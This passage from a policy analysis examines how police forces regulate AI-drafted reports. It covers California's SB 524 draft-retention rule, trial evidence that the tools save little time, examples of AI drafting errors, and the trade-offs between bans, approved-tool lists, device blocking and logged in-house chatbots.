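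California's SB 524 also addresses the worry about unfair cross-examination. Under the law, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer cannot treat it as something the officer once said. This removes much of the reason for throwing drafts away. California departments can no longer lawfully use a report-writing tool unless someone keeps the first draft, which gives Axon and its competitors a strong commercial reason to offer a way to save it.

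Both laws depend on officers being honest about using unapproved tools. If an officer pastes her notes into a chatbot on her phone and copies the result into a report, she should disclose that she used it in either state. But the department will have no draft or audit trail, and may never learn that she needed to provide them.

### Time saved and mistakes made

Police forces adopt these tools mainly to save time, but the best evidence suggests that they don't. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in an American patrol division in 2024, covering 85 officers and 755 reports. AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers took to write a report. A comparison of about 6,000 reports over a year also found no saving. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided against it because it did not save the time they had hoped for.

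Axon has publicised large time savings at other departments. These may be real, since report length and how much officers type vary between departments. But a department's own before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The trial tested an early version of the technology in one department, and language models have improved considerably since, so newer tools could save more time.

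Officers will still need time to check AI drafts even if the models improve. Suppose an incident lasts 40 minutes and the officer needs 30 minutes to type a report. If correcting an AI draft takes ten minutes, she saves 20. But if she also listens to the whole recording to check the draft, she spends 50 minutes, 20 more than typing the report herself. The saving therefore depends on her checking the draft from memory, which works best on the same day and for a simple incident. Mistakes are most likely to matter in court after a long and confused struggle, when checking from memory is least reliable.

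No one seems to have published a reliable error rate for AI-drafted reports in ordinary police use. There are only individual cases, such as a Utah report that said an officer had turned into a frog, and a report that named an officer who had not been at the scene. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, cited the second case in 2024 when they told local police they would not accept AI-written narratives. A department could measure the error rate by comparing a random sample of AI-drafted reports with the recordings. It could check some reports written without AI in the same way, since human reports contain errors too.

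### Bans, approved lists, blocks and a safe alternative

A complete ban is clear and cheap, but hard to enforce. An officer with ten reports to finish and a chatbot on her phone has a good reason to break the rule and little chance of being caught. Officers who keep using AI after a ban will hide it, so their supervisors cannot check the results. In the West Midlands, senior officers spent weeks giving MPs a false explanation, partly because the people who knew about Copilot had not told them.

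Lists of approved tools need to specify which tasks each tool is for, because Derbyshire's case shows that approving a tool is not enough. Kent's procedure does this with a table of examples, and the force plans to review it every three months. Some of its rules differ from Derbyshire's. A Kent officer may use Copilot to turn witness statements into a timeline, while a Derbyshire officer who entered the same statements would have broken the condition on personal data. Officers who move between forces or work on joint investigations could easily break a rule by mistake, which is a good argument for national rules.

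A force can effectively block outside chatbots on police computers and warn staff when they try to paste in a name or a crime number. It cannot block chatbots on personal phones, and some people will look for a way around the controls. Daily News reports that a Gloucestershire police staff member was dismissed for repeatedly bypassing security restrictions to use chatbots, although no better source appears to confirm this.

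If the force provides a chatbot that keeps data inside its own systems, officers have less reason to use chatbots on their phones, and the force can see what they ask. But putting a chatbot on everyone's computer will also encourage people who would never have used one, and some of them will trust it too much. Kent's procedure provides for authorised staff to view prompts only when there is a business need, such as a misconduct investigation, and by then the damage may be done. Somebody should also read a small random sample of prompts, as with search logs.

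Dorset Police recorded no disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI between January 2023 and May 2026. Its officers may have behaved well, or nobody may have checked for misuse, so a lack of disciplinary cases does not show that the rules are working.

The most sensible arrangement is for a police force to provide an AI tool whose use is logged and block others on police devices. The force would ban AI drafting only for a short list of documents, such as witness statements and decision logs, until someone has shown that a particular tool is safe for them. The head of information security can approve the blocking, but the chief constable should approve the list of permitted tasks, because that list determines how far AI can influence an investigation.

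None of this detects chatbot text from a personal phone, so the force also needs checks on the documents themselves. Each factual claim in an intelligence report should have a source that the reader can open, and the officer who signs the document should state whether AI helped to write it. A false statement about this would then itself be misconduct. The source rule is more reliable because it does not depend on the writer's honesty. It would also catch errors made without a chatbot, such as the figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam.
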